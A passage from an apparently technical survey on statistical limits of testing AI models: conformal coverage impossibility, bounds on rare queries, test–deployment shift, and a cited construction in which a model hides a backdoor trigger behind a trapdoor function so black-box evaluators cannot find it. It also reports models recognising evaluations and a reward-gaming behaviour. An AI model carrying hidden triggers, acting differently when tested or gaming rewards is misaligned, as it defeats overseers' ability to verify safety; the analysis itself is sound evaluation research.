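The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability density for a continuous unknown quantity θ, provided the density has a finite maximum. For any true value of θ, any small α and any probability *r* below 1, there is a false statement about θ to which the method assigns a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction *r* of repeated experiments.

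To prove this, let η be a number such that the maximum of the density is below η with probability at least *r*, and let *B* be a region around the true value of θ with volume α/η. Whenever the density stays below η, the probability of *B* is at most α, so the statement "θ is outside *B*" has probability at least 1 − α even though it is false.

The theorem proves only that some false statement is affected, which could be an artificial one that nobody cares about. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, gives only a partial account of which statements are affected. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that the problem is not limited to trivial cases, and gives an example from ordinary Bayesian analysis with 25 observations. In the satellite example, the affected statement is "no collision", which is exactly what an operator wants to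 assess. For other problems, Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check whether they care about the affected statements.

A stronger Bayesian reply is that false confidence doesn't arise if the prior probabilities are real and part of the assumed model, which *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts. In the opening example, if 99% of systems really are safe, then 99.6% of systems with 20 clean trials are safe too, and a decision based on that figure is sound on average. But the tests still miss 36% of dangerous systems, because justifying the 99.6% figure doesn't improve detection. The reply also requires knowing how common dangerous systems are, which evaluators don't know for new capability levels.

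Statisticians also disagree about the remedy. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, recommend confidence distributions, which look like Bayesian posteriors but have correct coverage by construction. They simulated satellites that were barely on course to collide. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method became more confident that there would be no collision, while their method gave more than 95% confidence to the wrong answer, "no collision", in only 5% of cases. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that this protection applies only to one-sided statements, such as "the distance is above 2". When the true distance was 2, a confidence distribution often gave high confidence to the false statement that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. For a danger threshold on a single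 scale, one-sided protection may be all an evaluator needs.

Martin and colleagues instead favour dropping the requirement that the support for a statement and the support for its opposite add up to one. They define the support for a statement as one minus the largest p-value among the possibilities that would make it false. After 20 clean trials in the opening example, the p-value for the dangerous level is 0.36, so "safe" has support of 0.64. The p-value for the safe level is 1, so "dangerous" has no support. The remaining 0.36 is assigned to neither statement. After only five clean trials, the support for "safe" is 0.23, whereas the Bayesian probability is already 99.2%. If a system is dangerous, the support for "safe" will reach 0.95 at most 5% of the time, however common dangerous systems are.

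## Limits on guarantees for rare inputs and extreme quantiles

An evaluator may want input-conditional coverage, meaning that a prediction set is right at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, for the exact prompt a user has typed, and not only on average over prompts or at one capability level. If inputs vary continuously, no finite set of tests can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about the data. A closely related proof shows that there are limits to what evaluators can infer from a sample of queries about queries rarer than those it contains.

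### No useful guarantee at every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the central result by adapting a lemma of Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method learns from *n* independent cases and has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. ("Almost" leaves out only inputs with a total probability of zero.) Now consider inputs that each have zero probability on their own, as every exact value of a continuous quantity does. At almost all of them:

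- If the outcome is a number, the prediction set is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.
- If the outcome is a category, the set includes each category with probability at least 1 − α, even a category that never occurs at that input.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) restate the numerical case more simply by saying that the expected length of the set is infinite.

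The proof changes the distribution in a place where the sample will almost certainly not look. Suppose a method breaks the rule for categories. Under some distribution *P*, there is then a region of inputs, with positive probability, where the method leaves out a category *y* with probability at least α + ε, for some positive ε. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Shrink the region until its probability η is less than ε/*n*. This is possible because no single input in it has positive probability.
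2. Define a new distribution *P′* that matches *P* outside the region but always gives the outcome *y* inside it.
3. A sample of *n* cases includes one from the region with probability at most *n*η. Otherwise, *P* and *P′* produce the same data.
4. Under *P′*, the method therefore still leaves out *y* in the region with probability at least α + ε − *n*η, which is more than α. But *y* is now always the true outcome there, so coverage is below 1 − α.

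If a region has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 cases misses it 99.9% of the time. The same argument applies to numerical outcomes, except that *P′* spreads the outcomes in the region over an enormous range.

Text is discrete, so a particular prompt can have a small positive probability η. The same argument shows that a valid method can leave out a given outcome with probability at most α + *n*η. For a prompt that makes up one in a billion queries, using 1,000 cases raises this limit from 5% to 5.0001%, which makes no practical difference.

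Vovk points out that a method can give narrow predictions at an input that occurs often enough, by using only earlier cases with the same input. AI evaluators can produce such cases by running one prompt many times, which gives an exact interval for that prompt's elicitation probability. The impossibility result therefore concerns prompts that nobody has run.

### Impossibility as a test without power

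*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, August 2026) derives the result from older theory. As in Neyman's construction, a prediction set leaves out the outcomes that a test rejects. Coverage of 1 − α means the test rejects the true outcome with probability at most α. A small set means the test usually rejects an outcome picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities.

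These two requirements conflict at an input $x_0$ that has zero probability. A guarantee for every distribution must also hold for one that differs only in making the outcome at $x_0$ uniformly random. The *n* earlier cases almost surely contain no example at $x_0$, so their distribution is the same in both cases. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam limits a test's power to α plus the distance between the hypotheses. Here the distance is zero, so the test rejects a random outcome with probability at most α.

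The set at $x_0$ therefore covers, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of the outcome space. The uninformative rule from the earlier example, which reports every outcome 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, achieves this bound for α = 0.05.

Vovk's theorem already implied this minimum size for categories. The new treatment shows why a more accurate predictive model or a better score function can't avoid it, since either would still have to distinguish two situations that produce identical data. Tibshirani and colleagues also use the testing approach to reprove that any method with average coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction, so switching to another distribution-free method doesn't help either.

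### Coverage on every large enough region

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, which is coverage of at least 1 − α within every region of inputs whose probability is at least some chosen δ, such as 1%. This guarantee would apply to any group of prompts that large, including groups the evaluator hasn't thought of.

Average coverage of 1 − αδ ensures coverage of at least 1 − α in every region that contains at least a fraction δ of inputs, by the same arithmetic as for the miss rate at a rare capability level. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, average coverage of 99.9% ensures at least 90% coverage in every region that contains at least 1% of inputs. A finite conformal bound with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 calibration cases because of the 1/(*n* + 1) limit.

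The table shows what 90% coverage requires as the regions get smaller. The last two columns give the interval's width relative to an ordinary 90% interval. One column is for normally distributed prediction errors, and the other is for heavy-tailed errors (a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom).

| Smallest region covered | Average coverage needed | Calibration cases needed | Relative width, normal errors | Relative width, heavy tails |
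|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 99% | 99 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 9,999 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 99.999% | 99,999 | 2.7 | 108 |

Raising average coverage looks like a crude solution, but Barber and colleagues prove that hardly anything better exists. Let $L_P(\beta)$ be the smallest average length that sets with average coverage β can have under the distribution *P*, even for someone who knows *P*. If no single input has positive probability, any method that meets the relaxed requirement for all distributions satisfies

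$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]\ \ge\ \inf_{0\le c\le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

At *c* = 1, the right-hand side is the length needed for average coverage of 1 − αδ. Smaller values of *c* correspond to a method that uses wider sets but occasionally returns an empty set at random. For normal errors with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the best value of *c* shortens the average interval by about 0.3% compared with *c* = 1.

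Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives a similar guarantee for individual inputs. If average coverage is at least 1 − α, then coverage is at least 1 − α/δ at all inputs except some with a total probability of at most δ. For a 95% method, setting δ = 0.1 gives coverage of at least 50% on at least 90% of inputs. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the shape of the data. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it guarantees nothing once δ is as small as α. It doesn't identify the inputs it leaves out, which could be the dangerous ones.

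Colombo shows that the bound improves if coverage varies little between inputs. On four standard datasets, the estimated variance of a 95% method's coverage was between 0.007 and 0.015. If the true variance were 0.01, coverage would be at least 65% on 90% of inputs. But to use an estimated variance, the evaluator needs a known limit on the error of the coverage estimate at every input. Even a limit of five percentage points is too large for the formula to guarantee any coverage on that 90%. Setting the limit from data alone has the same problem as the original guarantee, because a sample provides no evidence about errors in regions it missed.

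### The rarest query that a sample can bound

The same kind of hidden change limits what an evaluator can learn about the worst queries from a sample. Suppose the evaluator draws *n* queries independently and knows the elicitation probability of each one exactly. Let $e_m$ be the smallest value that at most one query in *m* exceeds. The evaluator wants an upper bound *U* that is at least $e_m$ with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of elicitation probabilities.

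The obvious choice for *U* is the highest elicitation probability in the sample. It is too low only if all *n* queries fall below $e_m$, and this has a probability of at most $(1-1/m)^n$. The bound is therefore valid if

$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^n\le 0.05.$$

For 1,000 queries, this holds up to *m* = 334. Vovk's formula for the coverage of a conformal method with a fixed calibration set gives the same limit when the threshold is the largest score.

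For rarer queries, the highest value in the sample isn't a valid bound, and no other calculation can replace it. To see why, take any population of queries and secretly replace a share *q*, slightly more than one in *m*, with queries that work every time. In the altered population, $e_m$ is 1. A sample contains none of the replacements with probability $(1-q)^n$, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the original population. A valid procedure can report a bound below 1 in at most 5% of samples from the altered population, so in the original population

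$$P(U<1)\le\frac{0.05}{(1-q)^n}.$$

With 1,000 queries and *m* = 1,000, the right-hand side is 13.6% in the limit as *q* approaches 1/*m*. The procedure must therefore report the useless bound of 100% in at least 86% of samples, and in at least 94.9% for the 1-in-100,000 query. This applies to every population, including one in which no query ever works. A procedure could report a lower bound in the remaining samples, but only by using its permitted 5% chance of error, like the rule that sometimes returns an empty set. In particular, if all 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of zero, a procedure that always gives the same bound for the same data must report 100%.

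A distribution-free bound below 100% for the 1-in-100,000 query requires 299,572 queries. The earlier Gumbel-tail forecast used 1,000 queries and gave a central estimate of 0.034% for that query. With the same 1,000 queries, the distribution-free bound is 100%, and the difference comes entirely from the forecast's assumption about the tail.

Rare queries have little effect on the average success rate *p*. A kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 can add at most 0.01 percentage points to *p*, even if it works every time. A thousand trials on independently drawn queries with no successes therefore give an upper bound on *p* of about 0.3%, even though they can't rule out such a query. The average is relevant to accidental harm in ordinary use, but it understates the risk from an attacker who finds the rare query and uses it repeatedly.

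### Why known capability levels are different

Neither proof rules out coverage at each true capability level, and Vovk's paper proves that calibrating on cases with the same label achieves it. Both proofs need a change that the sample will almost certainly miss, but an evaluator with 19 known dangerous systems has 19 observations at that capability level. If half of all dangerous systems behaved differently in tests, the chance that none of the 19 belonged to that half would be about two in a million.

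A change in only 1% of dangerous systems would go undetected 83% of the time, but it could lower coverage at the dangerous level by at most one percentage point. Coverage for that 1% could still fall to zero, because coverage at a level is an average over all systems at that level. The impossibility result would apply again if we required coverage for every combination of level and continuous test result.

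The number of levels also has to be small. If the true state were an exact position on a continuous capability scale, almost no two systems would share a state, and calibrating on known examples would fail for the same reason as before. The Clopper–Pearson interval, however, has coverage at all of the infinitely many values of *p*, because the binomial formula gives the distribution of results at each value. The evaluator therefore doesn't need examples of systems with that exact rate.

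### Choosing groups or reweightings in advance

Calibrating separately on a few observable groups avoids the impossibility because every group contains calibration cases. Barber and colleagues investigated how rich a collection of regions this approach can handle. They measure richness by VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For balls in *d*-dimensional space, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. Their method calculates a threshold for each sufficiently large region that contains the new input and uses the highest. If the VC dimension is far below δ*n*/ln *n*, the resulting intervals are close to the best that this approach could give with full knowledge of the distribution.

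At the other extreme, if the regions can pick out every subset of almost every set of 2*n* + 2 points, guaranteeing coverage on them for all exchangeable data is as hard as guaranteeing it on every region of the same size. With *n* = 1,000 cases, balls in 2,001 dimensions meet this condition. Language models often represent a piece of text as several thousand numbers, so "prompts similar to this one" may be too rich a family of groups if the evaluator measures similarity with those numbers.

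Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, replace regions with a class of weight functions *w(x)*. They aim for

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0$$

for every *w* in the class. If *w* is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation means that coverage in the group is 1 − α. If *w(x)* is the ratio of the probability of *x* in a new population to its probability in the old one, the equation means that coverage in the new population is 1 − α, as long as inputs and outcomes remain related in the same way. The method fits a threshold that varies with the input as a weighted sum of *d* chosen features, and one fit provides the guarantee for every reweighting in the class.

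According to *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (Areces, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), if the scores are continuous, the left side of the equation differs from zero by at most *d*/(*n* + 1) times the expected largest weight, where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of calibration cases. With ten groups and 10,000 cases, coverage in a group that makes up 1% of inputs could differ from the target by up to ten percentage points. Calibrating that group separately on its roughly 100 cases would keep the difference to about one point, so joint fitting is worthwhile mainly when groups overlap.

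These figures average over calibration sets. Areces and colleagues prove that, for a single calibration set, error over a class with VC dimension *d* can't in general shrink faster than $\sqrt{d\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, up to a constant. Duchi gives a similar limit for groups.

The evaluator also has to choose the class of reweightings before knowing which ones will occur. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes this criticism of Gibbs and colleagues' method and adds that its stronger guarantee may come with prediction sets too large to be useful. The method can also use much richer classes that approximate any reweighting. Coverage may then differ from the target, and the method returns an estimate of the coverage.

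*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to groups that may overlap and that depend on both inputs and outcomes, such as "toxic comments that mention religion". Calibrating by true class is a special case. The method also allows a case to belong to a group with some probability, which helps when the evaluator can't observe membership directly, as might happen with prompts written by attackers. The guarantee then assumes that these probabilities are correct.

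The guarantee is still weak for small groups because the bound on a group's coverage error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, one term of the bound alone requires about 32 million cases to bring the error down to five percentage points with 95% confidence at α = 0.05. The method did much better than this when Bairaktari and colleagues tested it on online comments divided into 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight demographic attributes and whether the comment was toxic. It had the smallest average coverage error of the methods compared once the calibration set contained more than about 500 cases per group. With 250 cases per group, calibrating only by class did better. Coverage was most accurate in groups with more than 2,000 cases.

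### Assuming smoothness or a parametric model

An evaluator can also assume that similar inputs produce similar results. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a method that gives more weight to calibration cases near a chosen point. It guarantees average coverage over inputs near that point, and the evaluator must recalculate the prediction sets for each new point. The guarantee holds without the similarity assumption, but a conclusion about the point itself requires it. For example, if the probability of scores falling in any given range differs by at most two percentage points between the point and the nearby average, then a local guarantee of 95% ensures at least 93% coverage at the point.

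The assumption that similar prompts give similar results is more plausible for a smaller group of prompts, but a smaller group contains fewer cases. Suppose an evaluator wants 19 calibration prompts that fall within one tenth of the full range on every feature. If prompts are spread evenly, this takes about 1,900 prompts in total with two features and 190 billion with ten. *Conformal Prediction*, a 2020 review, reports that local coverage leads to input-conditional coverage under mild regularity conditions, but only as the amount of data grows without limit. For a finite sample, the evaluator needs a numerical limit on how fast results can change as the features change.

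A parametric model requires far less data. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression, which models the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. Under this model, the standard prediction interval has exact coverage at every input because all the data help to estimate the same few parameters. Similarly, a Gumbel or Pareto tail fitted to moderately rare queries can forecast extreme quantiles. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong at the input or quantile of interest.

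### Which assumptions data can check

An evaluator can check coverage within a group directly by testing the prediction sets on new labelled cases from that group. If the evaluator draws 59 cases and the sets cover all of them, coverage in the group is at least 95% with 95% confidence. This check requires enough cases from each group, and a result for one group does not establish coverage in smaller groups within it.

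For reweighting, evaluators can use a sample of new inputs to check whether the chosen class describes the change in the input distribution reasonably well. They also need new outcomes to check whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. Neither check can confirm that the class includes future changes.

Two similar prompts with very different elicitation probabilities are enough to disprove a smoothness assumption, which limits how fast results change between prompts. Finding no such pair doesn't prove the assumption, because the model could still behave differently in a tiny region of inputs, and the impossibility proof uses this kind of change. A secret trigger phrase in a language model would be a real example.

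The same limit applies to a parametric tail. Evaluators can test the fit on the queries they have, and a visible curve in the highest scores is a good reason to reject a straight line. But a good fit can't rule out a rare kind of query that is missing from the sample. Confidence in the tail beyond the sample requires other evidence, such as evidence about how the model works internally. The proofs don't rule out using such evidence, because they assume that the evaluator learns about the system only from sampled cases.

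## When the tests differ from real use

All the bounds described so far apply to the kind of cases the evaluator sampled, so they hold in real use only if real use resembles the tests. Calibrating on each capability level protects against changes in how common the levels are, but not against other changes.

Suppose a model causes harm whenever an input meets one condition, such as being in a particular dialect, and never otherwise. A share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real inputs meet the condition. If ε is one in 100,000 and δ is 10%, then 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of containing no such input. If no test shows harm, the exact upper bound on the harm rate is 0.03%. That bound is correct for the test inputs, where the true rate is 0.001%, but the rate in real use is 10%.

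The earlier point that a rare kind of query adds little to the average success rate doesn't apply here, because the query is rare in the tests but not in real use.

### How far a change of inputs can move the risk

Even a change of wording can invalidate a calibrated threshold. In an experiment reported in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answered only when its confidence passed a threshold chosen to keep risk below 10%. The risk was 7.8% when the prompts used formal academic phrasing, but 20.3% when they asked for explicit reasoning steps. Recalibrating on prompts of the second kind reduced the risk to 6.7%. Angell and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each harmful query 25 times, and found that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

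As with coverage at a capability level, the size of the change in inputs limits how much the rate of harm can rise. If the model responds to each input in the same way in both settings, its rate of harm in use exceeds its rate in tests by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in tests and its probability in use. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same inequality to the expected risk of a conformal method. In the dialect example, the distance is about 0.1 if nothing else changes, so the bound rises from 0.03% to just over 10%. To calculate this bound, the evaluator has to know the distance, and test results alone contain no information about it.

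### The two-point argument

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit for evaluators who draw *m* independent test inputs and see only the model's outputs. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference in expected loss between inputs that meet the harmful condition and inputs that don't. The proof compares two models:

1. The safe model has the same expected loss whether or not an input meets the condition. The unsafe model behaves identically except under the condition, so its average loss in use is higher by at least δ*L*.
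2. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test input meets the condition, and both models produce the same outputs.
3. The evaluator then has to give the same estimate for both models, and no single number is close to both of their true losses.

For at least one of the two models, the expected absolute error of any estimate is therefore at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

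With ε = 10⁻⁵, *m* = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1, this is 0.0226, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The constant ¼ can be raised to ½. Whatever number the evaluator reports, its distances from the two true losses add up to at least δ*L*, so their average is at least δ*L*/2. This raises the lower bound on the error in the example to 4.5 points. The bound can't be improved much further, because an evaluator who knew these were the only two models could report 4.75% after a clean result and 10% otherwise, with an expected error of at most 4.75 points.

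The consequence for an upper bound is more severe. The unsafe model produces a clean result 90% of the time, so after a clean result, a 95% upper bound that depends only on the test results can't be below 10%. The evaluator would need 299,572 tests to rule out the unsafe model. The theorem's limit therefore depends on how many tests the evaluator can run. With a million tests, Srivastava's minimum error falls to about one in a million.

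This can happen even if the model isn't deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Another is a language model that evaluators test on few toxic messages, though some users write mostly toxic messages. An evaluator who thought of either condition could easily add tests for it.

### Evaluators who choose their queries

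Srivastava also considers adaptive evaluators, who choose each query in light of earlier answers and don't have to follow the test distribution. The proof hides the harmful condition with a random hash function, which scatters it over all possible inputs. Any new query then meets the condition with probability ε, however cleverly the evaluator chose it, and *m* queries find it with probability at most *m*ε. The minimum error is

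$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the example, this is about two in a million, one ten-thousandth of the minimum for passive sampling. A condition scattered at random also makes up, on average, a share ε of real use, so tests and real use no longer differ in this respect. A harm rate of one in 100,000 is far below the 10% in the original example, but it still matters for a system that answers 100 million queries a day.

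Srivastava makes a well-hidden condition common in use by assuming that someone in the deployment environment has a secret key. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert without the key. Each input has two parts, *x* and π, and the model misbehaves when the function maps π to *x*. The key holder can find a matching π for every *x*, so δ is 1. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding a match.

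This result also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function forwards. Otherwise, they could pick any π, calculate the matching *x* and trigger the behaviour at once. The construction is a reasonable model of a backdoor planted by an insider, but it's of little use for understanding ordinary differences between test prompts and users' prompts. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

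### Bounds when the weights are known

Suppose the evaluator knows the ratio of each kind of input's frequency in real use to its frequency in the tests. These ratios are the weights used in importance sampling, and multiplying the upper bound from the tests by the largest weight gives a valid upper bound for real use. In the dialect example, the largest weight is δ/ε. The table keeps δ at 10% and varies ε, the condition's share of the tests.

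| Share in tests (ε) | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Largest weight | Clean tests for a 1% bound on harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically none | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | practically none | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 100 | 29,956 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 1,000 | 299,572 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10,000 | 3.0 million |

Rare conditions therefore don't prevent a bound, as long as the tests include them often enough. If ε is zero, the weight is infinite and no number of tests gives a bound.

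Engineers who test nuclear protection systems have the same problem, since such a system must respond to several classes of plant incident whose frequencies are uncertain. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a simple bound for this case. Let $n_i$ be the number of tests in class *i* and $w_i$ the class's share of real use. If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is

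$$U=\max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its real use. When each class has the same share of the tests as of real use, the formula reduces to the rule of three.

One numerical example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If real use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the bound rises to 5.1% (an exact calculation gives 4.0%). Another 300 tests in that class would bring the bound back to 0.1%. If any of the five classes might grow by ten percentage points, the evaluator needs 300 extra tests in each. That adds 1,500 tests, only half the original total.

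AI evaluators could use the same formula with classes such as language, topic or access tier. The tests in each class must still resemble real use in that class. A harmful condition that is spread across the chosen classes can remain as rare in the tests as before.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting existing test results in a similar way, using a model of how often each class occurs. But its confidence interval relies on the normal approximation and has zero width when the tests find no failures, so Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is safer for rare failures.

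Estimating the weights adds further error. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee whose main error term grows in proportion to the largest weight, even when the weights are correct. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows for estimated weights, but its guarantee includes a term for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. Evaluators can't estimate this term without labelled outcomes from real use.

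### One set of tests for many environments

Evaluators often want results for several environments at once, such as different countries or groups of customers. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a property of a model's behaviour over a whole family of tasks, such as the average loss in every environment or the loss in the worst one. The paper then studies how many tests it takes to estimate such a property.

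Suppose there are *k* environments, and environment *i* produces the input *z* with probability $p_i(z)$. The evaluator draws all tests from a single distribution *q* and gives each result the weight $p_i(z)/q(z)$ when estimating the loss in environment *i*. The same tests can then serve every environment. Their usefulness for environment *i* depends on the χ² divergence, defined by

$$1+\chi^2(p_i\|q)=\sum_z\frac{p_i(z)^2}{q(z)}.$$

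This is the average weight of an input drawn from environment *i*. The χ² radius *V* measures how well the best single test distribution can cover the worst-covered environment:

$$V=\inf_q\max_i\chi^2(p_i\|q).$$

If all the environments are identical, *V* is zero. If they have no inputs in common, 1 + *V* equals *k*. An equal mixture of the environments then gives every input a weight of *k*, so 1 + *V* is at most *k*. Conversely, for any *q*, at least one environment's inputs have a total probability $q_i$ of at most 1/*k*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average weight in that environment is at least $1/q_i$, and therefore at least *k*.

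Wu and colleagues prove that the evaluator can estimate all *k* losses to within a margin *h*, with probability at least 1 − α, using a number of tests proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(k/\alpha)}{h^2}.$$

Their procedure splits the tests into blocks, takes the weighted average of each block and reports the median of these averages, so that a few very large weights can't distort the estimate. When the environments are disjoint, it requires slightly more tests than testing each environment separately would suggest. Wu and colleagues prove that some families need at least a constant times *k*/*h*² tests. Estimating only the worst loss is no easier, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment is worst.

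Overlap between environments greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose each environment draws with equal probability from a different half of the same inputs. If the test distribution is uniform over all the inputs, every weight is 0 or 2, so 1 + *V* is at most 2 however many environments there are. The number of tests may still have to grow with the logarithm of *k*, which Wu and colleagues show is unavoidable in general.

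They also prove a lower bound proportional to (1 + *V*)/*h*², but only if no single weight is too large. The condition is needed because *V* can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose an environment visits some region 0.1% of the time and the test distribution visits it once in a billion draws. That region alone raises the average weight to at least 1,000, but can change the environment's loss by at most 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator who accepts a margin of one percentage point can ignore the region. Whether a lower bound based on *V* holds without the condition remains open.

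In the dialect example, the average weight is about 1,001, so estimating the loss in real use takes roughly a thousand times as many tests if they are drawn from the original test distribution instead of from real use. All these results assume that the evaluator knows the probability of every input in every environment. Nobody knows these probabilities for the prompts people send to a language model, so in practice evaluators have to work with broad classes of prompts.

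### Claims that allow no exceptions

Averages can't establish claims about every input, such as that a model adds any two numbers correctly or never reveals a password. Wu and colleagues prove a strong negative result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. In their setting, the circuit has *n* yes-or-no inputs, and the evaluator can choose any queries and wants to estimate, to within an error of *M*, how many combinations of inputs make the circuit fail.

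The proof again compares two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on a secret run of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs. If the number of queries times 2*M* + 1 is at most a quarter of the 2ⁿ inputs, the evaluator misses the secret run at least about three quarters of the time and can't tell the two circuits apart. No estimate is within *M* of both zero and 2*M* + 1, so the evaluator can't guarantee even a two-thirds chance of being right for every circuit.

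With 40 yes-or-no inputs and *M* = 1,000, about 137 million queries are still too few. Considering only simple circuits doesn't help, because checking whether a number lies between two limits takes very few operations. Failures on 2,001 of about 1.1 trillion inputs would hardly matter if all inputs were equally likely in use, but they matter a great deal if an attacker finds them or real use concentrates on them.

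An evaluator who knows the model's structure can avoid this difficulty. A parity function computes whether an odd number of selected inputs are "yes", and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knew that a model computed some parity function, a wrong function would have only a one in 1,024 chance of answering ten random queries correctly. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, but haven't proved it. No comparable structure is known for large language models.

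### Taking the tests from real conversations

A more direct remedy is to draw the tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of responses that a grader marked as misbehaviour to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

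When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts for prohibited content got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got it right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and were not more accurate on average.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training reward. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. A confidence interval would not necessarily have included the actual rate. Two cases in 100,000 responses, for example, give an exact 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences,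 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users wrote contributed less to the errors.

The data excluded business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them. A much more capable model may also attract uses that don't appear in earlier conversations. Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. OpenAI cautions that the chats people volunteered may not represent more sensitive uses.

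Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

### Looking inside the model

Srivastava proposes a probe as one way around the limits of black-box tests. A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs that appear to meet the harmful condition. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of such inputs that it flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$. According to Srivastava's theorem, an evaluator can estimate the average loss in use to within *h*, with probability at least 1 − α, from

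$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2h^2}\ln\frac{12}{\alpha}$$

samples from real use and as many from the tests.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows both accuracy rates and already has random samples from real use. An evaluator who can see the losses on those samples can simply average them. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, averaging takes about 18,400 samples and no probe, while the theorem requires 1.5 million samples from each source and a probe of quality 0.8.

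The proof also contains a mistake. If the probe never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful inputs, every flagged input meets the condition. The average loss on flagged inputs then needs no correction, but Srivastava's formula doubles it. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated sample size for imperfect probes.

A probe is still useful when the harm itself is hard to see. The formula for how common the condition is in use is correct:

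$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

If a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 1.5% of all inputs, then an estimated 0.56% of inputs are harmful. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.5%, the estimate should be zero. For rare conditions, a small error in the false-alarm rate can account for the whole result. As with automated graders, we also need known examples to measure what share of harmful inputs the probe catches, and there are none for a trigger that nobody has found.

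### What monitoring adds

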